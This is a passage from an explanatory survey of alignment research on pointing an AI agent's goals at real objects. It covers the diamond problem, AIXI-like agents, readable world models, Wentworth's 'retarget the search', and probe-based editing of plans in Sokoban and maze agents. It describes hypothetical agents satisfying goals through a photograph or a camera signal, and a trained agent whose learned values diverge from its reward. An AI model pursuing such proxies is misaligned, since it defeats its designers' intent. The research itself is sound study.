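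*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a predictor that treats "X is true" and "someone said X" as different kinds of statement, so that people could ask it whether X is true instead of what a person would say about X. The predictor must also state the hidden causes it relies on and assign them mutually consistent probabilities. The method applies only to knowledge that the predictor can put into words, and an environment program doesn't produce verbal descriptions of the bits on its work tape unless someone has built it to do so.

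### Linear translations

A human simulator can also be useful if we know that it is one. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose modeling evaluators' false beliefs in order to correct for them.

They assume that people judge a course of events $\xi$ by a list of features, such as whether a piece of code works or has a security flaw. Let $\lambda(\xi)$ be the list of how strongly each feature is present, and let $R$ be the list of how much people value each one. The total value is the sum of each feature's strength times its value, written $\langle\lambda(\xi),R\rangle$. An AI system describes the same events with its own internal numbers, $\hat\lambda(\xi)$. A linear ontology translation is a matrix $\Psi$ that turns the system's numbers into the human features for every possible course of events:

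$$\Psi\,\hat\lambda(\xi)=\lambda(\xi)$$

If such a matrix exists, the goal carries over directly:

$$\langle\lambda(\xi),R\rangle=\langle\Psi\hat\lambda(\xi),R\rangle=\langle\hat\lambda(\xi),\Psi^{\top}R\rangle$$

So a weighted sum of human features is also a weighted sum of the system's internal numbers, with weights $\Psi^{\top}R$. As in de Blanc's method, the map runs from the unfamiliar model to the familiar one. But here nobody has to find the map, as long as it exists, because one can estimate the weights directly from people's ratings.

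The ratings reflect what people believe they saw, so the simulator is used to infer those beliefs. Suppose an evaluator values working code at 2 and a security flaw at −3. The evaluator rates one program −1 because it works but has an obvious flaw. A second program also works and has a flaw, but the evaluator misses the flaw and rates the program 2. Ordinary training would treat the second rating as correct and learn that this sort of flaw is harmless. If we know that the evaluator believed the second program had no flaw, we can infer from the two ratings that working is worth 2 and a flaw −3, so the second program is actually worth −1.

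In practice, Lang and Forré would use two versions of a large neural network, one to represent what people believe about the examples they rate and the other to represent what is really happening. They would fit weights to people's ratings using the first network's internal numbers, then apply the same weights to the second network's. This requires the same matrix $\Psi$ to work for both networks. To get a network that misses what people miss, they suggest prompting it to think like a human evaluator or using a version from earlier in training. If the evaluator's only disadvantage is that some information is hidden, they could use the same network for both and give it only what the evaluator saw when it represents the evaluator's beliefs.

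Lang and Forré call the choice of the first network the most speculative part of the proposal, and they had run no experiments. A network that imitates a person's answers may still represent the truth internally, in which case the correction fails. The ratings must also be varied enough. If no evaluator notices a security flaw, the ratings contain no information about how bad such flaws are. Lang and Forré also assume that the linear translation exists. Their evidence is that researchers have found many human concepts represented in language models as weighted sums of internal activity.

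There is no similar evidence for environment programs, and the assumption can easily fail, even in a small example. The earlier program stores a robot's square in four bits. If the goal is for the robot to stand on the square by the door, no weighted sum of those bits, even with a constant added, equals 1 for that square and 0 for the other fifteen, however the program numbers the squares. A more flexible map could represent the goal, but it would also have more ways to fit the same labels, including by reading the camera's signal instead of the robot's position.

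## Learners built so that their models can be read

Translating a goal into an environment program is hard mainly because the program can store its information in any format. A designer could instead fix the format before the agent starts to learn. The agent would consider only hypotheses written in a language whose parts the designer can recognise, and the designer would look for diamonds in whichever hypothesis predicted best. In the Arbital articles on the diamond problem, Yudkowsky suggests that a solution may need such a restriction.

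### Every sequence, but not every program

In AIXI, any program that outputs predictions can be a hypothesis about what the agent observes. Yudkowsky points out that a much narrower language for hypotheses can be just as general, as long as it has at least one hypothesis for every computable sequence of percepts.

Suppose that every hypothesis must describe objects with positions that push one another according to stated rules. This language excludes bare lists of machine instructions, but it still covers every computable sequence, because a hypothesis can describe a computer made of the permitted objects with a program loaded into it. If describing the computer takes 5,000 bits, the best hypothesis in the restricted language is at most about 5,000 bits longer than the shortest program.

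The same fact limits what the restriction can achieve. The designer wants the winning hypothesis to contain a room and a stone, but the language adds a penalty of only those 5,000 bits to a hypothesis containing a computer that runs an unreadable program. If such a program is more than 5,000 bits shorter than the best direct description of the room, the agent will adopt the computer. AIXI-atomic failed this way, although all its hypotheses were readable. A restricted language therefore helps only if the real world is easier to describe in it directly than through a simulation. A tight time limit should help too, because a program runs much more slowly on a computer made of simulated objects than it does when run directly.

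A modelling language can also be too narrow. The context trees of MC-AIXI-CTW, for example, are easy to read but cannot represent a Pac-Man ghost that left the agent's view ten moves ago.

### Networks of causes

Yudkowsky's first example of a restricted language, which he calls unrealistic, is the dynamic Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a set of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables pointing to it. A dynamic Bayesian network repeats its variables at every time step and has arrows from each step to the next.

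In the lamp world, such a network could have an arrow from the switch to the lamp, another from the lamp to the camera's signal, and a third from the signal to the report the agent receives. A photograph in front of the camera would be a separate variable with its own arrow to the signal. Unlike the two matching bits in a general environment program, the lamp and the signal occupy different places in the network. A designer who knows which variables are the switch and the report can identify the lamp as the variable that the switch changes and the signal depends on. An agent whose goal is about the lamp gains nothing from the photograph, because no arrow leads from the photograph to the lamp.

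These networks are general enough to imitate a Turing machine with limited memory. One variable represents each cell of the tape, a few more represent the machine's position and internal state, and the arrows carry out one operation per time step. So a network might predict well by simulating another program that simulates the environment. If the designer then looked for the cause of a picture of a diamond, they would find a cell on a simulated tape.

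That could easily happen if the network has no natural way to represent the environment. Moving objects, for example, are hard to represent because the network's list of variables is fixed. If there is one variable for each place in a room, carrying a stone across the room changes hundreds of variables, and none of them represents the stone itself.

Yudkowsky therefore imagines a richer language, with objects, causal relations between them, and a hierarchy of categories that group similar objects. The hope is that the simplest accurate hypothesis in this language would already include diamond as a category, say number 803,844, and that the designer would know where to find the list of categories.

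A preference for short hypotheses gives this hope some support. Suppose it takes 200 bits to describe how diamond behaves. Describing 1,000 diamonds separately would take 200,000 bits. A hypothesis with a diamond category describes that behavior once and marks each stone with the category's number, at about 20 bits per stone, for a total of about 20,200 bits. But if the agent has seen only one diamond, the category makes the hypothesis longer, at 220 bits instead of 200. And if all the clear stones in its experience behave alike, the shortest hypothesis may put diamond and glass in the same category. Compression produces categories that helped predict the agent's percepts, and these may not be the categories in its goal.

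A practical agent would also need to switch between levels of detail. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had yet proposed a way to do probability theory with multi-level maps of the world, even assuming unlimited computing power. He thought it would be major progress to describe a set of models with just two levels and a meaningful way to switch between them.

### Finding diamond in a readable model

Even with a suitable language, the designer has to write a procedure that locates diamond in the winning hypothesis. The procedure could identify diamond by its structure, searching the model for a kind of thing that contains six each of three smaller kinds (electrons, protons and neutrons, though they won't have those names in the model) and that bonds to four others of its own kind in a tetrahedron. The designer doesn't need to know the category's number in advance and can repeat the search whenever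 the model changes. If the search succeeds each time, it solves the problem of utility rebinding.

The weakness is that the designer has to guess how an unseen model will represent carbon. A model that stops at whole atoms contains no electrons to count, and one that describes nuclei as quarks may have no separate entry for protons. Small errors in the description also matter. It excludes the roughly 1.1% of natural carbon atoms that have seven neutrons, so an atom counts only if it and its four neighbours all have six neutrons, which is true of about 95% of the atoms in an ordinary diamond. The agent would have a reason to replace the rest. A detailed enough model of a chemist's computer might also contain a simulated crystal that matches the description.

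The designer could instead define diamond as the cause of certain pictures. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, gives the example of a teacher who shows an AI system objects and says which are strawberries. The teacher is labeling the object that caused the webcam's pixels, but the system may learn that the arrangement of pixels is the strawberry, in which case a photograph of a strawberry would also count as one. Yudkowsky describes getting the system to learn the teacher's concept as an open problem.

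A causal model at least lets us state the difference. But every picture has a long chain of causes. A picture of a diamond depends on the charge in the camera's sensor, the light that reached it, the stone, the person who put the stone there, and the pressure in the Earth's mantle where the stone formed. More examples can narrow down the candidates. Photographing the same stone in different light and with different cameras rules out any particular lamp or sensor, and a glass replica labelled "not diamond" rules out anything that merely looks like a diamond. But a replica that fools the teacher will get the wrong label. The distant civilisations in Christiano's argument are another possible cause, though a stranger one.

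ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* approaches the same problem through correlations. A glider is a small pattern that travels diagonally across the grid in Conway's Game of Life. If one glider sets off two sensors in turn, the glider is the reason their readings are correlated. ARC hoped to locate hidden structure in a model by searching for the reason behind such correlations in its output, and argued that a method that works for a glider should also work for a strawberry in a model of quantum fields. The method needs a formal definition of "reason" that distinguishes the glider from everything else in the calculation.

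Both descriptions and causes may match several things in the model. Yudkowsky would rather have the agent ask its programmers which one they meant than have it pursue a weighted mixture of all the matches. To ask, the agent has to locate the programmers in the same model. One could define them as the agents who caused the AI's code, but the code's causes also include the company that paid for it, the compiler and the programmers' own teachers. People might be easier to identify than diamond if the language has a standard way to represent agents. The programmers could also inspect the model themselves, but they would have to repeat this after every change in its ontology.

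### The dispute over inscrutability

All of this assumes that someone can build a capable learner with a readable model. In 2022 Yudkowsky complained on Twitter about the prospect of aligning systems made of billions of inscrutable numbers. Byrnes (2025), in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, asks what the alternative was supposed to be. He argues that facts such as "tyres are usually black" have to be learned, and that the learner behind GPT-3 was already simple and legible.

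Byrnes then argues that replacing the matrices in a model the size of GPT-3, which has 175 billion numbers, with an enormous causal graph wouldn't make it easier to understand. Learning that node 484280985 connects to node 687664334 with weight 0.034 doesn't help anyone. A model with 175 million numbers would hardly be easier to understand. People might cope with 175,000, but an average adult knows about 20,000 words, which leaves fewer than nine numbers for everything a person knows about each word.

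One commenter replies that what the algorithm learns could be legible even if the source code doesn't contain the facts. Before anyone knew how deep learning would turn out, one might have hoped for a learning algorithm that stored concepts in a known format and used them in known ways, even if there were a billion concepts. This is essentially Yudkowsky's richer language, and Byrnes's argument about facts doesn't rule it out. His argument does show that the readable part would be the format, and that the contents would still be vast.

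Another commenter defends the idea with a rule from computer security, that one makes a complex artefact safe by restricting how people construct it. It is often easy to prove things about software written in a formal language with well-behaved patterns, and very hard to prove anything important about an unknown program from the internet. The commenter's example is the Collatz conjecture. Take any whole number, halve it if it is even, triple it and add 1 if it is odd, and repeat. The conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to prove in almost 90 years when the comment appeared, is that this always leads to 1. An arbitrary program might contain a question like that, so the safer policy is to use methods of construction that never produce one. (Other commenters point out that people have checked the conjecture for every number up to $2^{71}$, which is enough for any program that starts from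 a 64-bit number.)

*Abstraction boundaries and bubbles of legibility* extends this policy from the learner to its surroundings. It proposes redesigning parts of the world so that automated reasoning can handle them, and giving those parts well-defined interfaces to everything outside. A diamond counter would be much easier to write for a vault in which every stone has a registered place. This approach might suit an agent with a limited job, but the goal of Yudkowsky's diamond maximiser covers the whole universe.

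Restricting a model's format does not by itself show what its parts mean. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (Wentworth, 2022) illustrates this with a textbook network in which the season affects both rain and a sprinkler, either of which makes the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery. The mathematics never uses the labels that make this network look easy to understand, so the same network could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, which affect sleep, which affects productivity the next day. Wentworth argues that interpreting a model means connecting its internal variables to things in the world, and that a variable labelled "tree" needs the same checking as an unlabelled neuron. He suggests that we may be lucky that neural networks are winning, because nobody is tempted to think they understand one.

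This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to read a learned network by its labels, because a learner doesn't produce any. An agent like AIXI is slightly easier to read, because the percepts and actions at the edges of the network have known meanings. In the lamp world, those percepts and actions and the arrows between them were enough to identify the lamp. They would narrow down the possibilities much less in a network with a billion variables between the camera and the controls.

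Commenters on Wentworth's article reply that differences of degree matter. If a probabilistic model solves a problem with 5 unlabelled parameters and a neural network needs 5,000, the first is easier to interpret. If the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is interpretable and the comparison is misleading. Another commenter says that discovering that a neural network works by performing Bayesian inference on a large Bayesian network would be a big advance in understanding it, even if the Bayesian network remained obscure. A designer who uses a Bayesian network from the start already has that understanding.

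A researcher in probabilistic programming, which represents models as programs with random choices, was more optimistic. The models these systems learn are usually readable, because people design the space of possible programs around concepts they understand. The researcher also lists large symbolic models that are useful and comprehensible, such as the Unity game engine, the software Pixar uses to render films, and a simulator of global epidemics. Byrnes accepts that a program for recognising handwritten characters can be readable, but expects that a model of everything, which might be a billion times more complicated, would not be. It would have to include the hunches of a great physicist at work, and it is unclear how anyone would label those in English.

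The game engine shows that a very large model can be understandable, but people wrote it, choosing and naming its parts as they went along. The researcher concedes that automatic program synthesis was still in its infancy, so we can't tell from this example whether a learner would arrive at parts that people could name.

### Readable values, unreadable world

Some commenters on Byrnes's essay suggest a compromise, that it may be enough for an AI system's values to be readable. A system far more capable than people will know many things they don't, so its world model can't be fully transparent to them. AIXI's formula already separates values from the world model, with a short bracketed sum of rewards for the first and an enormous mixture of programs for the second.

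A goal about the world has to refer to something in the model, and even a readable goal can be applied to the wrong thing. An agent with the goal "The lamp should be on" will switch the lamp off if it applies the goal to the wrong stored bit. The commenter who proposed the compromise agrees that one would have to state the values in the model's own terms, but warns that the model may not represent the things people care about, or that its concepts may differ slightly from theirs, so that a system optimising hard for the model's version ends up far from what they wanted. A commenter who works on AIXI considers this the hard part, and calls AIXI's programs an "insultingly rich" language for beliefs.

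An odd model can also lead an agent to pursue its goal in unexpected ways, even when every term in the goal is correct. Another commenter imagines a paperclip maximiser that comes to believe it lives in a simulation whose creators will make real paperclips if it does what they want. It still values paperclips, but someone who had read only its values would not predict its actions.

The compromise reduces the work because the designer has to understand only the few concepts that the goal mentions, and enough of the surrounding model to check that they behave properly. The designer can ignore the other 803,843 categories. But the language still has to keep each concept where the designer can find it, so its format must still be restricted. Only a goal about percepts avoids this requirement, and an agent could satisfy such a goal with the photograph.

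### Ruthenis's agenda

Thane Ruthenis's *Research Agenda: Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* (2025) is the most ambitious recent attempt to get a readable model. Ruthenis wants a process that turns a large and varied body of data into a symbolic model of the world, with no agent attached. Reading it would be like working through a huge piece of software while learning new physics from a textbook. People could then use what they learned, for example to work out how to align other AI systems.

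Ruthenis would allow any learning process that looks for the shortest description of the data in a language people can read, such as Python. The proposal doesn't call for symbolic learning methods, which have a poor record. A description without redundancy would store each shared fact once, at the highest level where it applies, which gives the model an orderly hierarchy. Including a neural network would make the description much longer, since GPT-3, for example, takes up 2.8 trillion bits at 16 bits per number.

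If Python were a poor language for describing the universe, the process would first define a better one and then use it. Ruthenis expects the definition to consist of small steps, each simple given the ones before. Someone confused by a term could trace its definition back to plain Python and work forwards from there. This would help with changes of ontology, because the definitions would show how to get from the old concepts to the new ones.

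Measuring description length in Python does not guarantee that the shortest description will be readable. Python can run an interpreter for any other language, so a description in an unreadable language is longer only by the fixed length of the interpreter. Similarly, a language of objects adds only the length needed to describe a computer built from them. The agenda therefore depends on the claim that the shortest description of the world is layered and comprehensible whichever language is used. The text of a shortest program also has almost no redundancy to help a reader. Ruthenis expects some difficulty of this kind and thinks practical adjustments can reduce it.

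A commenter on *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 4* challenged that central claim, arguing that if the fundamental laws of physics are very simple, then the laws and the initial state are enough to generate the whole history of the universe, and adding cells, companies and governments to the description only makes it longer. Ruthenis tried to answer this, then conceded that the original argument failed and offered a revised one, which he calls raw. Predicting further ahead requires specifying the initial state to more decimal places, and at some point describing the later structures takes fewer bits than listing the extra digits. The commenter replied that on this view it would be surprising for the laws of physics to be as simple as they are, and suggested instead limiting the memory a description may use, which might favour descriptions with several levels. A limit on running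 time could have the same effect, because predicting a government by simulating its atoms would take too long.

The first of the agenda's three problems is to learn a hierarchy of concepts from a fixed set of variables. For every group of variables, Ruthenis in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* creates a new variable for the information that all the members share, then removes whatever a larger group also shares. Applied to a toy shop's stock list, this would separate out what all products have in common, what the toys share, what the cars or construction sets share, and the details of each product. A LEGO car would come under both cars and construction sets.

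Shared information isn't enough, because some facts about a group can't be found in any single member. If two people each flip a coin, neither result alone gives any information about whether they match. Similarly, no single atom shows whether it belongs to a diamond. Ruthenis therefore adds a variable for each group's joint information before looking for what is shared. But this describes the two coins with three bits when two would do, so the description is no longer the shortest. Ruthenis had no settled answer to this. The method also requires too much computation, since five variables form 31 groups, counting each variable on its own, and the 31 resulting variables form more than two billion. Finally, it needs exact definitions of shared and joint information, and a commenter mentions a recent impossibility result for one general way of dividing information into such parts.

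The second problem is that concepts don't stay attached to the same variables. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2* again uses the example of a glider, which soon occupies none of the cells it started in. Likewise, a camera's pixels show different objects whenever the camera turns. A moving stone creates the same difficulty for a Bayesian network. Ruthenis suggests trying different transformations of the data, starting with those that past experience makes likely, until a familiar pattern appears, but had not yet expressed this mathematically.

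The third problem is that the process needs many examples of the same thing to learn a concept, but can't recognise them as examples of the same thing until it has the concept. Ruthenis admits in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3* to having done little work on this.

### Objections and results so far

Ruthenis's main evidence that a readable model of the world can exist is that people have one. We can call up concepts such as "cat" or "grammar", say what they mean and reason with them. One commenter objects that most human expertise can't be spelled out this way. People speak grammatically without being able to state the rules, and good scientists can't fully explain their taste in research problems. The commenter guesses, with great uncertainty, that requiring this kind of readability would set models back about four generations, so that a readable model extracted from a future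 GPT-10 would be about as useful as an ordinary GPT-6. Ruthenis replies that what people consciously know, including all of science, is already a vast readable structure, and that a superhuman model understood equally well would contain much new knowledge.

Another commenter cites Legg's theorem that very general predictors must be long. Wyeth also uses this theorem in *Glass box learners want to be black box*. Ruthenis answers the commenter that people find what they need in Wikipedia, even though it is far too long for anyone to hold in mind.

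The criticism about method is harder to answer. A researcher familiar with program induction, which searches for programs that explain data, thinks the agenda needs a revolution in that field or even a complete solution to its central problem. Researchers in that field have combined neural networks with hierarchical programs for years, and the critic couldn't see what Ruthenis would do differently. Ruthenis said the approach would draw on other areas of theory, but preferred to explain the details privately. The approach also has a safety problem, because an accurate model of the world has to include the people and AI systems in it, and some of them might try to influence whoever consults the model. Ruthenis lists this among the main ways the project could fail.

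Ruthenis published the five posts between 22 and 26 September 2025, and they contain arguments and examples but no experiments. In a later update, Ruthenis was still working on the first of five steps, a mathematical definition of a well-structured model. The update gave a 50% chance of completing the theory within 2027 and an 80% chance by the end of 2028. The fourth step, finding an algorithm that runs in a reasonable time, might need an insight as large as deep learning.

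Working systems exist on a much smaller scale. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes an agent called TheoryCoder that learns to play grid-world games. A large language model writes a Python program that predicts the effect of each action, based on what happens in the game. The designers supply general concepts such as "move to", and the agent connects them to each game. It plans first with these concepts and then with the detailed program. TheoryCoder succeeded on a varied set of games where methods that directly wrote a program for choosing actions did poorly.

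TheoryCoder fits Ruthenis's distinction between the process and its output, since an unreadable neural network does the learning and produces a model that people can read. Wentworth's warning still applies to the variable names, because a language model can name a variable "diamond" whether or not the variable tracks diamonds. But an inspector can test a name by changing the variable and seeing which predictions change. This is manageable in a grid world with a few kinds of objects. The general concepts there are readable because people wrote them.

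## Pointing an existing search at a new goal

A designer who can find the diamonds in an agent's model still has to make the agent pursue them. In 2022 John Wentworth, later a co-author of the work on natural latents, suggested doing this by changing as little of the system as possible. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* argues that, with good enough tools for reading a trained system, people could edit its goal directly and skip the complicated training schemes that alignment researchers were proposing. Wentworth calls this strategy "Just Retarget the Search".

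### Wentworth's proposal

The designers first find the system's internal concept for the goal they want it to pursue. Then they find the internal process that searches for plans, and rewire it or set its input so that it looks for plans that achieve that goal.

This requires two assumptions. The system's concepts must roughly match the ones people would use to describe the target, which Wentworth calls natural abstraction. The system must also contain a retargetable search, meaning a process that can plan for many goals and takes the goal as an input. A car's route finder works like this, since the same code finds a route to any address.

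If both assumptions hold, the strategy removes the inner alignment problem, the risk that a trained system will pursue a goal other than the one its designers trained it for. The designers set the goal themselves, so the goal that training produced no longer matters, though they still have to choose a good one.

Wentworth warns that the system may have no single concept for the target, so the designers might have to combine several. Some targets will be easier to express than others, and Wentworth guesses that the user's intention is more likely to be a workable target than human values. The designers would probably have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, starting when it is only partly formed, to keep the system from pursuing another goal in the meantime. A change of ontology could also break the link to the target, as it does for AIXI-atomic. Wentworth doesn't consider the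 strategy robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

### Retargeting AIXI's relatives

Wentworth had trained networks in mind, so how the strategy applies to the four bounded designs is an inference from their definitions.

The bounded mixture agent has the kind of search that Wentworth hopes to find. The designer can replace the planner's sum of rewards with another quantity, and Mennen's formula already includes a function, $u$, for a goal about diamonds. The only difficulty is finding the concept of a diamond, which the designer has to do separately in every program that has much weight in the mixture. When new percepts eliminate the leading programs, the designer has to find the concept again in the programs that replace them. It is also doubtful that these programs use natural abstractions, because the mixture favours programs only for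 being short.

MC-AIXI-CTW, which predicts with context trees, also has a separate planner, and a designer could give that planner a goal about observations. In Pac-Man, the planner could score plans by the number of steps at which the agent sees a ghost, rather than by reward. The trees already predict the observation bits, so the agent could start approaching ghosts without retraining. It might do this badly at first, because an agent that has learned to run from ghosts has little data on what happens when it stays near them. But editing the planner could not give the agent a goal about a ghost that has dropped out of its memory.

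In AIXItl, any planning happens inside whichever policy program is winning. If the designer edits that program, it becomes a different program, which AIXItl won't use without a new proof about its self-ratings. A new goal also invalidates the old proofs, so the search through all $2^{l_P}$ possible proofs has to start again. This second setup would take as long as the first, but for a goal about the history, the designer wouldn't need to read any of the programs, because the new search would select suitable ones.

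AIQI, the model-free design, has no planner to redirect and doesn't need a world model. Its predictors output the return under the old goal, and the return under another goal can't be worked out from those numbers. If the new goal depends only on observations, the designer could recalculate the returns from the stored history and retrain the predictors. But that history would come from an agent pursuing the old goal, and Kim and Lee's game of several moves shows that AIQI can go wrong when it learns from another player's history. For a goal about diamonds, the designer would also need a world model to calculate the returns.

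### Surgery on a trained network

The commenter on Byrnes's essay who would settle for readable values also proposed a version of retargeting based on AIXI's structure. The commenter hopes researchers will find an equivalent of AIXI inside a trained network, with neural machinery in place of the environment programs, and then modify the part that handles reward. The commenter expects training to produce unreadable values, but thinks people could replace them with values that at least have a readable structure.

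The new goal would have to refer to concepts in the network's own model, and those concepts may be missing or slightly wrong. The AIXI researcher's complaint that Turing machines are too rich a language for beliefs applies fully to AIXI's own programs. A neural network of fixed size is a more limited language, so replacing the goal might be easier there, though nobody in the exchange argues this.

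The commenter would rather give the system corrigibility, a willingness to let people correct it, than a full set of human values. A roughly corrigible system might let people fix its remaining errors, whereas one with roughly right values might not. But the commenter suspects that corrigibility is even harder to specify.

A slightly wrong concept is dangerous because a planner chooses whichever plan scores highest, even if the score is a mistake. The risk grows with the number of plans it compares. Suppose a learned diamond counter is accurate for all but one plan in a million, and for those rare plans it counts a thousand diamonds where there are none. If no plan actually yields more than ten diamonds, a planner that compares ten random plans has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of choosing a miscounted one. The chance is 63% if it compares a million plans, and almost 100% if it compares a billion.

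When the agent uses a mixture of environment programs, misreading even one low-weight program can also lead it to choose the wrong action. Suppose the designer has read every program correctly except one, which carries a millionth of the weight. For this program, $u$ wrongly counts a billion diamonds after a certain action, which adds 1,000 to that action's expected utility. If the best alternative would actually produce 500 diamonds, the agent still takes the action with the inflated utility.

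Capping utility would reduce the second problem, and penalising plans that differ too much from familiar behaviour would reduce both. An agent chasing errors in its goal might act incoherently instead of competently pursuing some strange goal. That would make it less dangerous, but it still wouldn't produce diamonds.

### Would a trained system contain a general search?

In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted that the systems people care about would contain a retargetable search. Shah regards the idea that they would as a very specific claim about how intelligence works, with only weak arguments behind it. Shah also points out that search is slower than heuristics, which are rules of thumb that give good answers quickly. A model that can perform $10^{15}$ operations can't compare $10^{100}$ plans. It might compare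 ten, or a million, but then most of the work is in generating good plans to compare, so changing how the model ranks them may not help much.

Wentworth replies that efficient search uses heuristics too, and that many of them don't depend on the goal. The standard example is A*, an algorithm for finding the shortest route. At each step it extends the route through the point $n$ with the lowest value of

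$$f(n)=g(n)+h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the distance travelled so far and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the distance that remains. One can get such an estimate by dropping a constraint from the problem. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance. From the square (0, 0), that distance is 5 if the goal is at (3, 4) and 10 if it is at (6, 8). Moving the goal changes the estimate, but the rule for calculating it stays the same, so someone who retargeted this search would only have to supply the new location.

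Shah distinguishes a system that is nothing but a search that serves one fixed goal from a system that uses search as a subroutine. In the first kind, training favours shortcuts that work only for that goal. Wentworth has the second kind in mind, with a search that also calls itself to solve smaller problems along the way. As evidence, he lists tasks that a colleague carried out over a couple of years, such as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. The same person planned all of these, so something in that person's mind must accept new goals. Someone editing the system would change only the outermost goal, and the search would still set its own subgoals.

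Shah accepts that a learned program could have this structure and sees no very strong reason why retargeting would fail if it did. He and Wentworth still disagree about how common the structure is. Shah expects systems to be much more closely adapted to their training tasks, with search playing a minor part, and doesn't think one could easily retarget an adult human even with full access to the brain. Wentworth thinks one basically could, but that the resulting person would pursue a single aim relentlessly and so be very unlike ordinary people, who act mostly on habit.

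Another commenter uses the chess program Stockfish to argue that retargeting would make a system perform much worse. Stockfish combines a general search with heuristics for judging which positions are likely to lead to a win. Someone who wanted it to maximize its number of pawns at some point in the game could keep the search, but would have to replace the heuristics and recompute the endgame tables. Similarly, a system that understands human values might still be poor at predicting which actions promote them in the long run. Other commenters answer that a system general enough to be dangerous must already handle many goals, and that a retargeted system could be inefficient and still do well enough, particularly if people retargeted its competitors too. The first commenter expects the loss of performance to matter even under moderate competition.

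The bounded mixture agent is an extreme case of this trade-off. Its planner works equally well for every goal because it tries every possible future and uses no heuristics, but this also makes it too slow to be useful. A practical planner needs heuristics, and the more of them depend on the goal, the less of the agent remains useful after retargeting.

### Plans inside Sokoban players

Researchers have begun to test these claims on trained networks that play small games. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Like AIQI, the agent is model-free, and its designers gave it neither a model of the game nor a planner.

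Bush and colleagues looked for plans by training linear probes, simple classifiers that take the network's internal activations as input. For each square of the board, one probe predicts which way the agent will next push a box off it, if it ever does. A second predicts from which direction the agent will next step onto the square. Both did far better than probes given only the board. Together, the predictions for all the squares form connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they improve if the agent has to wait five steps before moving.

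The researchers then altered the agent's plans. In 200 levels, the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and in another 200 it could push a box along a short or a long route. It normally took the short one. Using the directions the probes had learned, the researchers added the direction for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the direction for the desired move to the activations at the start of the long one. The agent passed the test if it solved the level by the long route.

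| Layer edited | Walking route, probe edit | Walking route, random edit | Box route, probe edit | Box route, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

So model-free training can produce something like a planner, with plans that people can find and change. An agent without a built-in world model may still have something to retarget. But the edits changed only the agent's route, and its goal was still to put every box on a target.

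In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how a network of the same type builds its plans. Its memory consists of 96 channels, each storing one number for every square. They found that 59 of these channels store planned movements. For example, a high number in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right. Erasing what these 59 had carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Editing the movement channels directly made the agent take a different action, chosen by the researchers, in 88.1% of cases.

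The network's weights extend each path one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it. Where two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 let the agent solve a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. This mechanism's main features also appeared in four other networks that the researchers had trained separately.

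Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent is a mesa-optimiser, a learned system that searches for ways to achieve a goal. They also found that its learned values differ slightly from its training reward. Training deducted 0.1 per step, but the numbers in the agent's path channels don't represent path length. The agent prefers short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and it tends to take whichever path connects first. The researchers exploited this to make it choose the longer of two routes.

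This supports part of Shah's objection. Someone who found and replaced the agent's stored values would leave its preference for short routes intact, because that preference comes from how the search runs. This is harmless in Sokoban, but it shows that part of a learned search's goal can be built into the search procedure.

### Moving the cheese

An older experiment comes closer to changing a goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network of 3.5 million parameters that other researchers had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When it was somewhere else, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Three distances measured in the maze predicted whether the network would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4%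 for always guessing that it would.

About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels track the position of the cheese. The researchers set a single activation in one of these channels to a high value, leaving the other 32,767 activations at that point in the network unchanged. The agent then often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that corresponded to the edited activation.

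To measure how well this worked, Mini and colleagues calculated the probability of each step on the direct path to a chosen square and took the geometric mean. This mean, averaged over the squares of small mazes without cheese, was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.695 per step, an agent would have less than a 3% chance of following a ten-step path without a detour. Squares far from the route to the top right corner were harder to reach. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must also track the cheese somewhere outside those channels.

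The edit seems to change where the network represents the cheese as being, rather than give it a new kind of goal. The two have the same effect when the new target is another place in the maze. But if the network doesn't represent the target, such as the longest corridor, there would be no activation to set. The method is therefore closer to giving the network a false observation of cheese than to replacing the sum of rewards in AIXI's equation.

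Results from a language model are less encouraging. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as it moved towards a goal on a grid. The researchers could decode a map of the grid from the model's activations. They then ran the model on pairs of situations in which the agent or the goal was in a different place and a different move was needed, and copied one layer's activations from one run into the other. The model's move didn't change in any of 456 attempts, so being able to read a map from a network isn't enough to redirect it. This doesn't prove that the model has no goal one could change, because other layers may carry the same information and outweigh the edit.

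### Would the agent accept a new goal?

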